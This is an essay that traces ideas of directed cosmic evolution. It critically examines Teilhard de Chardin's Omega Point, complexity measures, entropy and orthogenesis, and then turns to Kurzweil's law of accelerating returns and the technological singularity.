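# Cosmic evolution and the Singularity: directed complexity from Teilhard de Chardin to Kurzweil and Vinge

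## Trend, law and purpose: what the argument is about

Cosmic evolution is the view that a single history connects the first particles with stars, planets, living things and human culture. Several writers see a direction in this history, towards greater complexity and more mind, and some think technology will carry it across a decisive threshold. For the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), the threshold was the Omega Point, a final centre on which consciousness converges. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge write of a technological singularity, roughly the point past which superhuman intelligence transforms human life.

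People who discuss these ideas often conflate three claims. The first is that complexity has risen, in the sense that the most complex things today are more complex than anything that existed long ago. This is a claim about a trend, and we can settle it from the historical record. The second is that a law, or at least a tendency, pushes complexity upwards. This is a larger claim because it gives a reason to expect the rise to continue here and to happen on other planets too. The third and largest is that complexity rises for the sake of an end. Philosophers call explanation by ends teleology, and anyone who offers such an explanation has to show that the end helps to explain the steps that led to it.

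A trend can arise without any bias or purpose, as a simple game shows. A thousand people start with no money, and each tosses a fair coin a hundred times, taking a penny from the bank on heads and paying one back on tails. A player who has nothing stays at zero on tails. By the end, the average player holds seven or eight pence and the richest has about thirty, although the coin is fair and nobody set out to produce a rich player. Average wealth rises only because everyone starts at zero and cannot go below it. If players could go into debt, the average would stay near zero. Biologists call this a passive trend, and some think the history of life is an example.

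A law does not imply a purpose either. The evolutionary biologist Ayala (1970) points out in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* that a stone falls according to a law, but it makes no sense to explain its fall by a purpose the fall serves.

### Purpose without foresight

Organs make it hard to keep purpose out of biology. In 1802 the English clergyman William Paley described the human eye, with its transparent lenses, its black lining and its nerve at exactly the distance where an image forms, and concluded that somebody must have designed it. In 1859 Charles Darwin accepted that eyes are for seeing but explained their origin differently. Organisms inherit small differences. Those whose differences help them in their surroundings leave more offspring, so the helpful differences become common. Mutations, the source of new differences, occur whether or not the organism needs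 them.

Ayala uses the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to show how this process builds combinations that chance alone would almost never produce. He starts with a strain that streptomycin kills and that cannot grow without histidine, an amino acid. About one cell in a hundred million mutates to resist streptomycin, so a culture of two to three billion cells contains twenty or thirty resistant ones. Within hours of adding the drug, those few have several billion resistant descendants. About four cells in a hundred million mutate to grow without histidine, so when the resistant population is moved to a plate with streptomycin and no histidine, about a hundred cells found colonies. The chance of both mutations arising independently in the same cell is four in ten million billion. Finding one such cell by chance would mean searching something like a million of the original cultures, whereas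 two rounds of selection produce a hundred in a day or so.

The experimenter chose the drug and the plate. In nature, climate, predators and food supply do the selecting, and nobody chooses them. Ayala applies this reasoning to Paley's example, arguing that our ancestors have had light-sensitive organs of some kind for at least half a billion years and that each improvement spread because it was useful at the time. Selection depends only on present conditions. Desert plants, for example, have adapted to drought in several unrelated ways. Cacti store water in their stems, other plants stay leafless until it rains, and others pass most of the year as seeds. Most species that ever lived have left no descendants. Ayala concludes that evolution as a whole has no specified goal, and he rejects by name two of the immaterial forces that people had proposed to explain its direction, including Teilhard's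 "radial energy".

Ayala still thinks it correct to say that fish have gills because gills serve respiration, but other biologists wanted a safer way to speak of purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), work on feedback in machines inspired the biologist Colin Pittendrigh to coin "teleonomy" in 1958. A thermostat holds a room at a set temperature without wanting to, and a mammal's body regulates its own heat similarly. Pittendrigh wanted a word for this kind of end-directed organisation that didn't suggest a future state causes a present one. The worry was reasonable. The biologist Ernst Mayr later listed critics' objections to teleological language: that it brings in a special life-force, makes causes run backwards, conflicts with mechanical explanation and attributes minds to mindless things. Ayala was lukewarm about the new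 term because it needs as much explaining as the old one, and because biologists mostly reserved "teleonomic" for self-regulating systems, which excludes such things as the human hand.

Mayr called the growth of an embryo teleonomic because it follows a programme that the animal inherited in its DNA. He did not apply the term to the evolution of these programmes, which follows no such programme. So the fact that eyes are for seeing is no evidence that their evolution was directed towards a goal.

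### What counts as complex

Teilhard considered a thing more complex if it has more elements, more kinds of element, and more numerous and varied links between them. The philosopher Steinhart (2008) takes this definition from *The Future of Man* in his paper *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*. The definition is sensible, but it does not yield a number, and attempts to supply one conflict in instructive ways.

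One obvious measure of complexity is information in the technical sense, the amount needed to specify which state a system is in. If the possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, the information is H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where K is a constant. In a perfect crystal, one arrangement is overwhelmingly probable and H is close to zero. In an isolated gas, every arrangement is equally probable and H is at its maximum. A living cell falls in between, because its molecules move and change but most conceivable arrangements of them would be dead. By this measure the gas is the most complex of the three, so H does not match what people mean by complexity.

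In *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet (2010) therefore define complexity as C = H × D, where the disequilibrium D = Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)² measures how far the probabilities are from being equal.

| | Information H | Disequilibrium D | Complexity C = H × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | maximum | about zero | about zero |
| Cell | intermediate | intermediate | above zero |
| Crystal | about zero | maximum | about zero |

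Now the cell ranks first, and the crystal and the gas tie for last. In the simplest case, a system with two states, C is zero if one state is certain or if both are equally likely, and it peaks at about 0.15 when the probabilities are roughly 89% and 11%.

It is doubtful whether this captures complexity either. *Comment on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, a critique of a similar formula, objects that multiplying order by disorder guarantees low scores at both extremes but does not show that the product measures complexity. The formula it criticizes gives the same score to any two equally disordered systems, however different their structure. López-Ruiz and colleagues' measure avoids this problem, since with three or more states the same H can go with different values of C. But C depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which parts connect to which, and those links were half of Teilhard's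 definition. López-Ruiz and colleagues also point out that measured complexity changes with the scale of observation. A computer chip, for example, is a tangle of components under a microscope but a black box with a row of pins to the naked eye.

Steinhart prefers the physicist Charles Bennett's "logical depth", the time a computer needs to generate an object from a program with almost no redundancy. Crystals and random gases are both shallow by this measure, because a short program generates a crystal quickly and the long program for a gas does little more than print a list. Deep objects have a long history of computation or slow physical change, and living things are plausible candidates. Logical depth is closer to what Teilhard had in mind, though it is very hard to measure. Anyone who claims that the universe has grown more complex has to specify the measure and the scale.

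### Entropy and the open Earth

H, the measure that ranks the gas first, is the thermodynamic entropy when all states are equally likely and K is Boltzmann's constant. Entropy stands roughly for disorder. The second law of thermodynamics is that the total entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, never falls, so such systems tend towards the top row of the table. López-Ruiz and colleagues show that C always declines once a system is near equilibrium but can increase while the system is still far from it. Entropy and complexity can therefore grow together for a while.

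Evolution is consistent with the second law, even though living things are more ordered than the matter they came from, because the Earth is not an isolated system. Opponents of evolution who have argued that the law rules it out treat the Earth as isolated. The Earth receives energy from the Sun, whose surface is at about 5,800 kelvin, as a small number of energetic photons, mostly of visible light. It sends the same amount of energy back to space at about 255 kelvin, as infrared. Kleidon (2020), in *Understanding the Earth as a whole system*, puts the ratio at about 22 photons out for every photon in. This is close to the ratio of the two temperatures, a little under 23, because the average energy of a photon is proportional to the temperature of the body that emits it. Egan (2010), in *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life*, uses temperatures of 6,000 and 300 kelvin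 and gives 20. Energy spread over twenty times as many photons has much higher entropy, so the Earth exports far more entropy than it receives, and order can increase locally while total entropy still rises.

The physicist Bunn (2009), in *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, calculates that sunlight produces more than enough entropy to offset the decrease evolution requires, even on deliberately unfavourable assumptions. An earlier estimate had supposed that each organism is a thousand times less probable than its ancestor of a century before. Bunn thinks this factor is far too low, because assembling the proteins of one bacterium over the whole history of life would already require a factor of about 10²⁵ per century. He therefore sets an upper limit on the entropy decrease. He starts with a dead Earth where every atom of today's living matter floats in the air in simple molecules,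 and supposes that making life means putting each atom into its exact present quantum state. The entropy must then fall by about 10⁴⁴ in units of Boltzmann's constant. Sunlight striking the Earth produces about 3 × 10³⁷ of the same units every second, enough to offset the whole decrease in less than a year, and life has existed for some four billion years.

This removes an objection to the rise of complexity but doesn't explain why complexity rises. The Moon also absorbs sunlight and radiates it away as infrared, and nothing lives there. Kleidon goes further, arguing that some flows of energy settle at an optimum. Warm ground under cooler air drives convection, but convection carries heat upwards and so reduces the temperature difference between them. Its power is greatest at an intermediate flow, which carries about half of the absorbed sunlight from the surface into the atmosphere. If the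 flow strays from that level, the resulting change in temperature brings it back. Observed climates fit this prediction reasonably well. This physical tendency produces something that looks like regulation towards a goal in a system that has neither organisms nor a goal.

### Spencer, Bergson and orthogenesis

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer gave evolution a direction before Teilhard did. He argued in 1857 that everything develops from the uniform to the varied, and he found this change in the solar system, the Earth's crust, embryos, languages and societies. His reason was that every cause has more than one effect. Lighting a candle, for example, produces heat, light, gases and air currents, each with further effects. Variety must therefore multiply wherever anything happens. This is a law in the full sense and needs no purpose. Its weakness is that effects can be varied without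 being organised, as in an explosion.

The French philosopher Henri Bergson found such schemes too mechanical. In *Creative Evolution* (1907) he proposed an *élan vital*, an original impulse that passes from generation to generation and splits into diverging lines. He emphasized that scallops and vertebrates, on separate branches, both have elaborate eyes. Yet he denied that evolution has a fixed destination, since a plan complete from the outset would leave nothing to create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the *élan vital* among the late forms of vitalism, the doctrine that physical properties alone cannot explain life.

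Orthogenesis was the version with the most support among working scientists. The German zoologist Wilhelm Haacke introduced the word in 1893, and Theodor Eimer popularised it five years later. The theory held that an inner tendency drives lineages along a set path, regardless of natural selection. Fossils seemed to support it, especially the apparently steady progress of the horse, and some supporters believed that a trend could continue past the point of usefulness and drive a species to extinction. The theory was not always mystical, and Eimer himself rejected the idea of life-forces.

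Biologists dropped orthogenesis for several reasons. As fossil collections grew, lineages that had looked like straight lines turned out to have many side branches. Nobody found a mechanism in heredity that could keep a lineage on a course. From the 1930s, the combination of genetics with natural selection explained the real trends without such a mechanism, since a lineage that faces the same pressure for a long time will keep changing in the same direction. By 1948 Mayr, then editor of the journal *Evolution*, was advising against using the word because so many geneticists took it to imply something supernatural. Variation does have local biases, because some mutations are more frequent than others and some changes of form are easier for an embryo to make, but these biases fall far short of a path towards mind.

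### The positions

Teilhard, who worked during the decades when orthogenesis collapsed, held all three claims: complexity has risen, a tendency in matter drives it, and the Omega Point is its goal. Kurzweil defends the trend and a law of acceleration. His view of purpose is less clear, since he writes, in a passage Steinhart quotes, that evolution moves "inexorably toward our conception of God" without ever reaching it. Vinge's argument requires only machines that can design better machines, not a cosmic law or purpose.

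The computer scientist Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds three elements in every careful account of the singularity: acceleration, a break in human history, and superintelligence. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who measures galaxies, organisms and machines on one scale of energy flow, accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence, but he denies the break and sees no reason to rank the coming step above earlier ones. Many evolutionary biologists would accept only a trend toward greater complexity, which may have no force driving it.

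They disagree about whether evolution favours complexity or merely spreads out from a simple beginning, and whether brains and technology had to appear. They also disagree about whether the dates of past milestones point to a coming break, and how far physics would let intelligence extend. Even if there is a direction, we would still need an argument that anyone has a duty to help it along.

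## Teilhard de Chardin: evolution converging on an Omega Point

Teilhard became a priest in 1911, trained as a palaeontologist in Paris and did much of his fieldwork in China, where he studied the fossils of Peking Man. He finished his main book around 1940, but his Jesuit superiors forbade him to publish it, and it came out only in 1955, the year he died. *The Future of Man*, a collection of essays, followed in 1959, and the two books together make a single argument that starts with the atom and ends with God.

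In *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard de Chardin (1955) wanted readers to take his argument "purely and simply as a scientific treatise". He also wrote that he was only setting events in order and made no claim about their deepest causes. Much of the later debate is about whether the argument is scientific and whether it avoids such claims.

### An inside to matter

Teilhard argues that an apparent exception in nature is always a general property that has become strong enough to see. Radium seemed anomalous when chemists first isolated it, but it revealed something about all matter. The mass of every moving body changes with its speed, but the change is noticeable only at enormous speeds. He infers that consciousness, which is plain in human beings, must exist faintly in all matter, as an inner side (the "within") to the outer side that physicists study. He uses "consciousness" for any inner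 life, from the dimmest perception to human thought.

Panpsychism is the doctrine that all matter has some mental aspect. Steinhart, who is otherwise sympathetic to Teilhard, calls his version obsolete. That is too quick, since philosophers such as Galen Strawson and Philip Goff have defended panpsychism in this century. But Teilhard's own argument for it is weak. Liquidity, like consciousness, is obvious in some places and not in others, yet a single molecule of water is not slightly liquid. To accept his argument, we would need to know that consciousness is like mass, which every part has, and not like liquidity, which only the whole has, and examples from physics cannot show this.

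According to Teilhard's law of complexity-consciousness, the creature with the richer and better organised structure has the more developed consciousness. He counts the links between elements as well as the elements themselves, so size alone does not make something complex. A crystal can keep growing, but it only repeats a small pattern. A large organic molecule is a closed unit that can combine with others into larger units, as happens in a cell. Teilhard also uses the law to explain why physicists never observe the within. Simple particles are so numerous and so alike that only their averages can be seen, and these follow mechanical laws. Complex things are fewer and more individual, so their spontaneity becomes visible.

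Teilhard then needed to connect mind with energy. He observes that we must eat to think, but the same slice of bread can fuel any number of different thoughts, so calories do not convert into ideas at a fixed rate. He proposes that all energy is fundamentally psychic and has two components. Tangential energy links a thing to others of the same complexity, and is roughly what physicists mean by energy. Radial energy draws it towards greater complexity and a more unified centre. In his account, the two reinforce each other. Particles with spare tangential energy join in a more complex arrangement, which raises their radial energy, and that increase leads to new arrangements.

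Teilhard saw that the total amount of energy would then grow, contrary to the law of conservation, but he argued that the growth is too small to notice except where radial energy is very high, as in human beings and their societies. This is one of the few points where a measurement could count against him, and the American chemist Wilbur Atwater had already made one around 1900. Atwater had volunteers live for days inside a sealed calorimeter, a chamber that measures heat, and the energy they gave off matched the energy in their food to within one per cent. Teilhard did not give a unit for radial energy or a way to measure it.

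### Brains and the threshold of reflection

Most of the countless changes in living things look like mere variety. Teilhard picks out the important ones by asking which go with a richer inner life, and concludes that they are changes in the nervous system. He sorts animals by how far their nerves have concentrated into a brain, and finds that this order matches the order in which they appeared. Some dinosaurs had brains narrower than their spinal cords. Mammals have larger and more folded brains, and placental mammals are ahead of marsupials. Early carnivores had a smooth cerebrum, unlike their descendants. Among insects, too, the nerve clusters gather towards the head. He takes the growth of nervous systems to be evolution's main axis and writes that "therefore it proves that evolution has a direction".

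Teilhard accepted a role for natural selection. He thought Darwinian chance dominated among simple organisms and was essential even among complex ones, but that something inside the organism had to seize on the lucky accidents. He asks whether the tiger has long fangs because its line inherits, develops and passes on "the soul of a carnivore", which reverses the usual order of explanation. He called the whole rise of consciousness a grand orthogenesis, at a time when biologists were abandoning the word.

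Teilhard expected to be accused of following Lamarck, the French naturalist who preceded Darwin. In *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, the philosopher Vidal (2021) distinguishes Lamarck's idea of a force that makes organisms more complex from his idea that organisms inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life, and thinks Teilhard accepted only the first. Teilhard's example of the tiger makes it hard to believe that he rejected the second.

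Teilhard then argues that no quantity can increase forever without a change of state. Water warms steadily until it boils, and slices through a cone shrink steadily until only a point is left at the tip. He finds two such thresholds in the history of the Earth. The first is the living cell, and the second is reflection, the power of a consciousness to turn its attention to itself and know that it knows. From reflection came mathematics, art, deliberate invention and anxiety about the future. Upright walking had prepared the way by freeing the hands to take over work from the jaws, so that heavy jaw muscles no longer confined the skull.

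Teilhard insisted that no individual could have been partway to reflection. It was a step "from zero to everything", so it must have fallen between two individuals, and he called it quite certain that no animal knows that it knows. Later experiments make this doubtful. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton gave rhesus monkeys memory tests that they could sometimes decline in favour of a smaller but certain reward. They did better on tests they chose to take than on compulsory ones, which suggests that they could tell whether they remembered. If so, they had some knowledge of their own knowledge, which is the intermediate case Teilhard ruled out.

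### A thinking layer round a closed globe

Successful groups of animals usually split into separate species as they spread, but human beings covered the planet and remained one species. In his introduction to *The Phenomenon of Man*, the English biologist Julian Huxley contrasts this with birds, which have about 8,500 species, and insects, which have more than half a million.

Teilhard gives two reasons why the branches of humanity converge. The first is that thought lets people exchange customs and ideas, and marry, across the lines that would otherwise separate them. The second is that the Earth is round, so the room to spread out is limited. For most of prehistory, people who wanted more room could move on, but from the Neolithic onwards the available land filled up and growing populations had to live closer together. The railway, the car and the aeroplane then extended each person's reach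 from a few miles to hundreds, and radio, in his account, made everyone present everywhere at once. He suspects that humanity might have spread out thinly and amounted to very little on an endless plain. Because the Earth is a globe, its branches behave like meridians, which separate at one pole and meet again at the other.

The result is the noosphere, from the Greek *nous*, mind. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess had already called the living layer of the Earth the biosphere, and Teilhard added a thinking layer on top of it. Huxley dates the word "noosphere" to 1925. The philosopher Édouard Le Roy, Teilhard's friend and Bergson's successor at the Collège de France, used it in lectures that he published in 1927. Teilhard later said he believed the word was his own but that Le Roy had launched it. The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who lectured in Paris in the early 1920s and knew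 both men, adopted the term from Le Roy.

Vernadsky's idea of the noosphere was more sober. He studied how chemical elements circulate through living things, and he noticed that people had begun to move and transform matter on a geological scale. Factories, for example, were producing metallic aluminium in bulk, though it hardly exists in nature. His noosphere is the biosphere in a new state, reorganised by human science and labour. Unlike Teilhard's, it has no inner side and does not converge on anything. Vidal rightly points out that the idea can therefore stand without Teilhard's religion. Teilhard's noosphere is also harder to define than Vernadsky's, much of which can be measured in tonnes. Even Huxley could not tell whether Teilhard's consisted of thinking people or of the ideas and products they live among.

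### The planetary "super-Brain"

In a 1947 essay, Teilhard described the noosphere as an organism with its own heredity, machinery and brain. Vidal reprints the essay with a commentary on every paragraph.

A baby born today is as helpless as one born a hundred thousand years ago, and nothing that people have learned since has entered the chromosomes. People pass on that knowledge through schools, libraries, laws and customs. Teilhard illustrates the difference with two animals born in captivity. A young otter knows what to do when put in water because its genes supply the behaviour, whereas a young baboon released into the wild makes all kinds of mistakes because it should have learned from other baboons. In humans, learning from others has become the main form of inheritance. Biologists and anthropologists now study this as cultural evolution, and Teilhard's point here needs no charitable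 reading.

Teilhard next considers machines. Other animals turned their own limbs into tools, such as hooves or pincers, and could not turn them back. People made tools outside the body and kept their hands free for other uses. By 1947 each machine depended on many others for its manufacture and use, and Teilhard thought that together they were forming one mechanism around the Earth.

Teilhard thought part of that mechanism served as a brain. He wrote that radio and television linked people in a shared consciousness and might anticipate direct telepathy. He also thought "those astonishing electronic computers", which ran at hundreds of thousands of signals a second, would transform research by relieving people of tedious work and speeding up thought. This was perceptive for 1947, two years after the first general-purpose electronic computer ran. Some admirers say that he foresaw the Internet,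 but as Vidal observes, he discussed computers and communication networks in the same paragraph without connecting them.

Teilhard took care to note that a brain's cells do not think, while every member of a "Brain of brains" does. He also admitted that no centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared on Earth to play the part that the "I" plays in a person. He was less careful about economics, and welcomed mass unemployment because he thought machines were releasing human energy that would now flow into research, which would soon be the principal function of humanity. He called putting the unemployed back to work at the machines a "biological absurdity". Vidal reports that in 2018 the world had the equivalent of 8.8 million full-time researchers, about 0.11% of the population.

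The process would end, perhaps after several million years, when humanity as a whole reflected on itself as the first human being had done. Teilhard expected this to happen on Earth, and thought a union with thinking life on other planets infinitely improbable.

### Why Omega must already exist

Teilhard reasons that if evolution is a rise of consciousness, it should culminate in a supreme consciousness, the Omega Point. The highest quality we know in our own consciousness is that it is personal, a centre that can say "I". He concludes that Omega must have this quality to the highest degree, so it cannot be an impersonal energy or collective.

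Teilhard argues that Omega must also preserve individuals as individuals. People leave ideas, discoveries and works of art behind them, but he considers these only shadows of their makers. The real achievement of a life is the self, a unique centre that reflects the universe in its own way and cannot be passed on to anyone else. A universe that gathered up consciousness but lost the conscious persons would waste nearly everything. Teilhard thinks individuals would stay distinct in Omega because union differentiates its members, as when cells specialise in a body or two lovers become more themselves. In his view, egoists are right to value their own uniqueness, and their only mistake is to seek it alone.

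Teilhard gives two reasons why Omega cannot lie wholly in the future. The first is that only love, he thinks, can unite people without erasing their individuality. Pressure can pack them together, but the result may be an ant-hill, as in the totalitarian states of his day. Nobody can love an abstraction, or a being that will exist in a few million years, so Omega must be present now to attract us. The second reason is that people would lose the will to go on if they understood that all their work would perish with the planet, so there must be something that does not perish. If Omega were merely the last product of evolution, it would depend on physical parts and die with them. It must therefore be independent, actual, irreversible and, in the end, beyond space and time. In his account, an animal's radial energy sinks back into tangential energy when it dies, but a human being's escapes to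 Omega.

Both reasons rely on inferring that something exists because people need it. But a shipwrecked sailor's need for a ship is no evidence that one is coming. The psychology is also doubtful, since many people work hard for their grandchildren even though they expect the Sun to die.

An Omega that already exists avoids one old difficulty with teleology, because no cause has to act backwards from the future. But Teilhard never identifies any molecule, gene or lineage that would have behaved differently without Omega, so Omega does not help explain the steps of evolution.

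The same reasoning made Teilhard sure that no disaster would end humanity before it reached its goal. He grants that a comet, an earthquake, microbes, sterility, war, or a slow decline could strike at any moment, yet says "we have higher reasons for being sure that they *will not* happen". In his view, life and thought each appeared only once on this planet, so nothing could replace humanity if it failed. The whole movement of the universe would then have miscarried, which he had already decided was absurd. He concludes that humanity will reach its goal, "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly".

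This is the worst argument in the book, because the fact that a thing is irreplaceable shows how much we would lose with it, not how safe it is. The conclusion follows only if one already believes that the universe's purpose will not fail, and by this point Teilhard is using that belief to support the evidence, when the evidence should support the belief.

### The Church's warning

Teilhard's trouble with Rome began in the mid-1920s, when he lost his teaching post in Paris over a private note on original sin. The doctrine assumed that humans descended from a single couple, while evolution suggested they descended from a larger population. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, he wrote that scientists could not detect two individuals so far back in time, which left room for whatever another source of knowledge might require. When his essay on the noosphere appeared in 1947, a fellow Jesuit, Pierre Charles,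 added a note assuring readers that it did not conflict with theology. Vidal interprets this as an attempt to protect Teilhard.

Another worry was pantheism, the belief that God and the universe are one. In *Teilhard de Chardin and our Time*, Sethna describes the Church's deep concern about it. Teilhard has a fair defence in his own text, where he describes Omega as a distinct centre and rejects the pantheism in which persons dissolve like grains of salt.

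On 30 June 1962, seven years after Teilhard's death, the Holy Office, the Vatican department that guarded doctrine, issued a formal warning, or *monitum*, about his works. The Holy Office found ambiguities and serious errors in philosophy and theology throughout them, but did not judge the science. It urged bishops, heads of religious orders and rectors of seminaries and universities to protect people, especially the young, from the works. The Church never put his books on its Index of Forbidden Books. In 1981 a senior cardinal warmly praised him on the centenary of his birth, but the Vatican soon explained that the warning still stood.

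Later popes spoke more favorably of Teilhard. A Wikipedia article on *The Phenomenon of Man* (2019) quotes a passage by Benedict XVI about Teilhard's "great vision" of a cosmic liturgy, in which the whole cosmos becomes an act of worship. Such praise for his theology is not evidence for his biological claims.

### Medawar, Simpson and Polanyi

The most famous attack came from the British immunologist Peter Medawar, who had just won a Nobel Prize. In a 1961 review that shares the book's title, *The Phenomenon of Man*, Medawar called most of the book nonsense and said that Teilhard could escape a charge of dishonesty only because he had first deceived himself. The review is funny and often unfair, but it contains serious objections.

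One objection is that Teilhard passes off metaphor as physics. He uses words such as energy, tension, force and dimension without their scientific definitions, while relying on the authority those definitions give them. He describes consciousness as a form of energy in one place, as a dimension in another, and elsewhere as something made of particles that can be more or less concentrated. A reader cannot tell what would follow if any of this were true.

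Medawar also criticizes Teilhard's claim that complexity in animals increases "in geometrical progression" from single-celled creatures upwards. In a geometrical progression each term is a fixed multiple of the last, as in 2, 4, 8, 16, so the claim requires a numerical measure of complexity, and Teilhard used none. Medawar goes further and denies that complexity is the kind of quantity that could form such a series. This is too strong, because Charles Bennett's logical depth and the formula of López-Ruiz and colleagues both assign single numbers to complexity, even if nobody agrees that they are the right ones.

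According to Medawar, Teilhard claims that nervous systems grow more complex over evolution but leaves out the lines of descent in which they do not. Teilhard excludes plants because they have no nerves, and insects fit his account poorly. The apparent direction of evolution depends on the trait he chose to follow. Someone who ranked living things by their ability to photosynthesise could put plants at the top and treat animals as a side branch.

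Teilhard gives an answer of a kind in *The Position of Man in Nature and the Significance of Human Socialization*, an essay in *The Future of Man*. He treats greater coherence as an infallible sign of greater truth, and he thinks the tree of life is more coherent when measured by the brain than by any other yardstick. He also concedes that the variety of living forms had obscured the old picture of a steady rise towards man. But coherence is easy to achieve when one can choose both the yardstick and the cases.

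The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson was a friend of Teilhard's and one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory. In a 1960 review of the book for *Scientific American*, he complained that Teilhard presented conclusions drawn from religious convictions as results of science. He also objected to orthogenesis, which he was well placed to judge because he had worked out the branching history of the horse.

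Simpson and Teilhard had earlier disagreed about politics. In a 1941 paper, Simpson defended the place of the individual in evolution, and Teilhard dismissed the paper in his 1947 essay as an outburst of "antitotalitarian fervor". Teilhard condemned Nazism and communism for enslaving people, and rejected the idea that one race could advance at the expense of the rest. But he also wondered whether totalitarianism was "the distortion of something magnificent". Vidal finds such language highly problematic, though he notes that the French word can mean simply "as a whole". He also reports a continuing dispute over theologian John Slattery's 2017 charge that Teilhard supported racist eugenics.

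A gentler criticism came from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. He might have been an ally, because he too rejected the standard genetic account of evolution. In *An Epic Theory of Evolution*, Polanyi (1960) was puzzled that so many people who should have disagreed with Teilhard's book praised it. Huxley, for example, held that natural selection acting on genes was the only mechanism of evolution, yet he introduced a book that describes life as actively striving upwards. Polanyi's explanation was that Teilhard had dismissed every question about heredity, so readers with opposite views could each find their own views in the book. He admired it as an epic poem, a new Genesis that keeps close to the facts, but he thought it brought the problems no closer to a solution.

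### Replies, and what they save

Teilhard himself ruled out reading the book as poetry, which would have excused much in it. He writes of the forces of love that drive the fragments of the world together: "This is no metaphor; and it is much more than poetry." His later essay *The Stuff of the Universe* still describes spiritual energy as a second species of energy, different from the electrical and thermal kind. Other readers call the work philosophy. Sherman, in *Barfield Scholarship*, stresses that Teilhard named his system a "hyperphysics" or a "phenomenology" of the universe, meaning a description of the whole as it appears to us, mind included. This reading is fairer to his intentions, but it means that the authority of palaeontology can no longer be used to support the system.

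Huxley gave the book its most influential endorsement in English, but his support was more limited than its tone suggests. In his introduction, he proposes that complexity is a precondition of mind, not its cause, and that Omega might be merely a new state beyond which we cannot see. He also could not follow Teilhard in reconciling evolution with Christianity. Medawar retorted that the book is about this reconciliation.

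The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky was better placed to judge Teilhard, since he was both a leading Darwinian and a Christian. In *The Biology of Ultimate Concern* (1967) he defended Teilhard while acknowledging that his thought combined science with metaphysics and theology. He thought "orthogenesis" was an unfortunate word for a view that allowed evolution to go wrong. He preferred Teilhard's term "groping", for the way life tries everything and keeps what works, which he considered a good description of natural selection. This reading is persuasive for some chapters, but it does not fit the passages in which a divine centre draws the world onward against the odds.

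Recent defenders mostly rebuild Teilhard's system. Steinhart replaces consciousness with computation, so the law becomes the claim that more complex systems are more powerful computers. He defines one computer as more powerful than another if it can simulate the other but not vice versa. Medawar had hinted at something similar when he said that radial energy could be equated with information. The new law is clearer and no longer attributes minds to atoms. But it is a different law, because a machine can compute a great deal without giving us any reason to think it feels anything, and feeling and personality led Teilhard to Omega.

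Vidal concedes that orthogenesis is out of date and that talk of spiritual energy is unscientific. He tries to support the complexity-consciousness law with a principle from cybernetics, the study of control. The principle is that a system needs at least as many responses as there are kinds of disturbance to stay stable. He argues that as surroundings grow more complex, organisms need better models of them, and those without such models die out. This argument relies on selection rather than the inner drive Teilhard proposed. But it does not apply to all organisms, since bacteria cope with changing surroundings largely by multiplying fast and mutating, with very little modeling of those surroundings.

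The evolutionist David Sloan Wilson goes furthest, calling the book scientifically prophetic and saying that what Teilhard meant by the Omega Point is achievable in the foreseeable future, in remarks quoted by the Wikipedia article. That may be true if he means worldwide cooperation. But Teilhard describes Omega as already existing outside time and preserving those who have died, so people could not achieve it.

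A charitable reader can therefore keep quite a lot: culture as a second system of heredity, machines as a single network, and humanity as a geological force. The geometrical progression is a careless phrase that can be dropped with little loss. Medawar's objection about energy is fatal to the mechanism, because radial energy can't push anything if it is only a metaphor, and no measurement has ever detected it as a literal force. His objection about brainy lineages also stands. Even if brains had grown independently in several branches, someone would still have to explain why brains are the measure of the whole. The case for Omega depends on choosing that measure and on assuming that our hopes for the universe must be fulfilled.

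## Ray Kurzweil: accelerating returns and the six epochs

Ray Kurzweil made his name with pattern-recognition machines, including a device that read printed books aloud to blind people and, later, dictation software. He recalls in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that he came to forecasting through business. He decided that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, not because engineers cannot make them work. He therefore began to chart how fast processors, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design products for the parts that would be available at launch. His father died of a heart attack at fifty-seven, and according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) Kurzweil also traces his interest in future technology to that loss and expects to bring his father back. He told *Rolling Stone* that a person is software that nobody has backed up.

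Kurzweil expanded the charts into a theory of the whole history of the universe. Unlike Teilhard, who never gave a unit for his radial energy, Kurzweil provides equations, doubling times and dates, so we can check many of his claims.

### Each stage builds the next

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that an evolutionary process uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, and that its rate of progress therefore grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal period of time. He considers technology a continuation of biological evolution. DNA, for example, gave life a record of what had worked, which it could use for further experiments. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, and later engineers used computers to design better ones.

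Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth runs out for any single method, or "paradigm", just as rabbits in a new country stop multiplying once they have eaten the grass. Each paradigm's progress follows an S-curve that is slow, then fast, then flat. But as one method nears its limit, he argues, money and talent move to another, which starts a new S-curve, and the successive S-curves together continue the exponential growth. His best example is computing, where he counts Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth paradigm, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. It did slow down at about that time, and manufacturers now stack memory in layers.

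This is a fair description of computing in the twentieth century, but nothing guarantees that a new method will arrive when the old one reaches its limits. Jet engines replaced propellers as Kurzweil describes, yet airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. He maintains that the law applies to all technology and that information technologies merely let us measure it precisely, but they may be the only technologies for which it has held so well.

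The whole chain may also be one large S-curve. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends a view of this kind, in which entropy follows an S-curve and complexity, roughly the rate at which entropy changes, follows a bell curve. It forecasts that AI will add slightly more complexity than the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome did, and that later milestones will add less and less.

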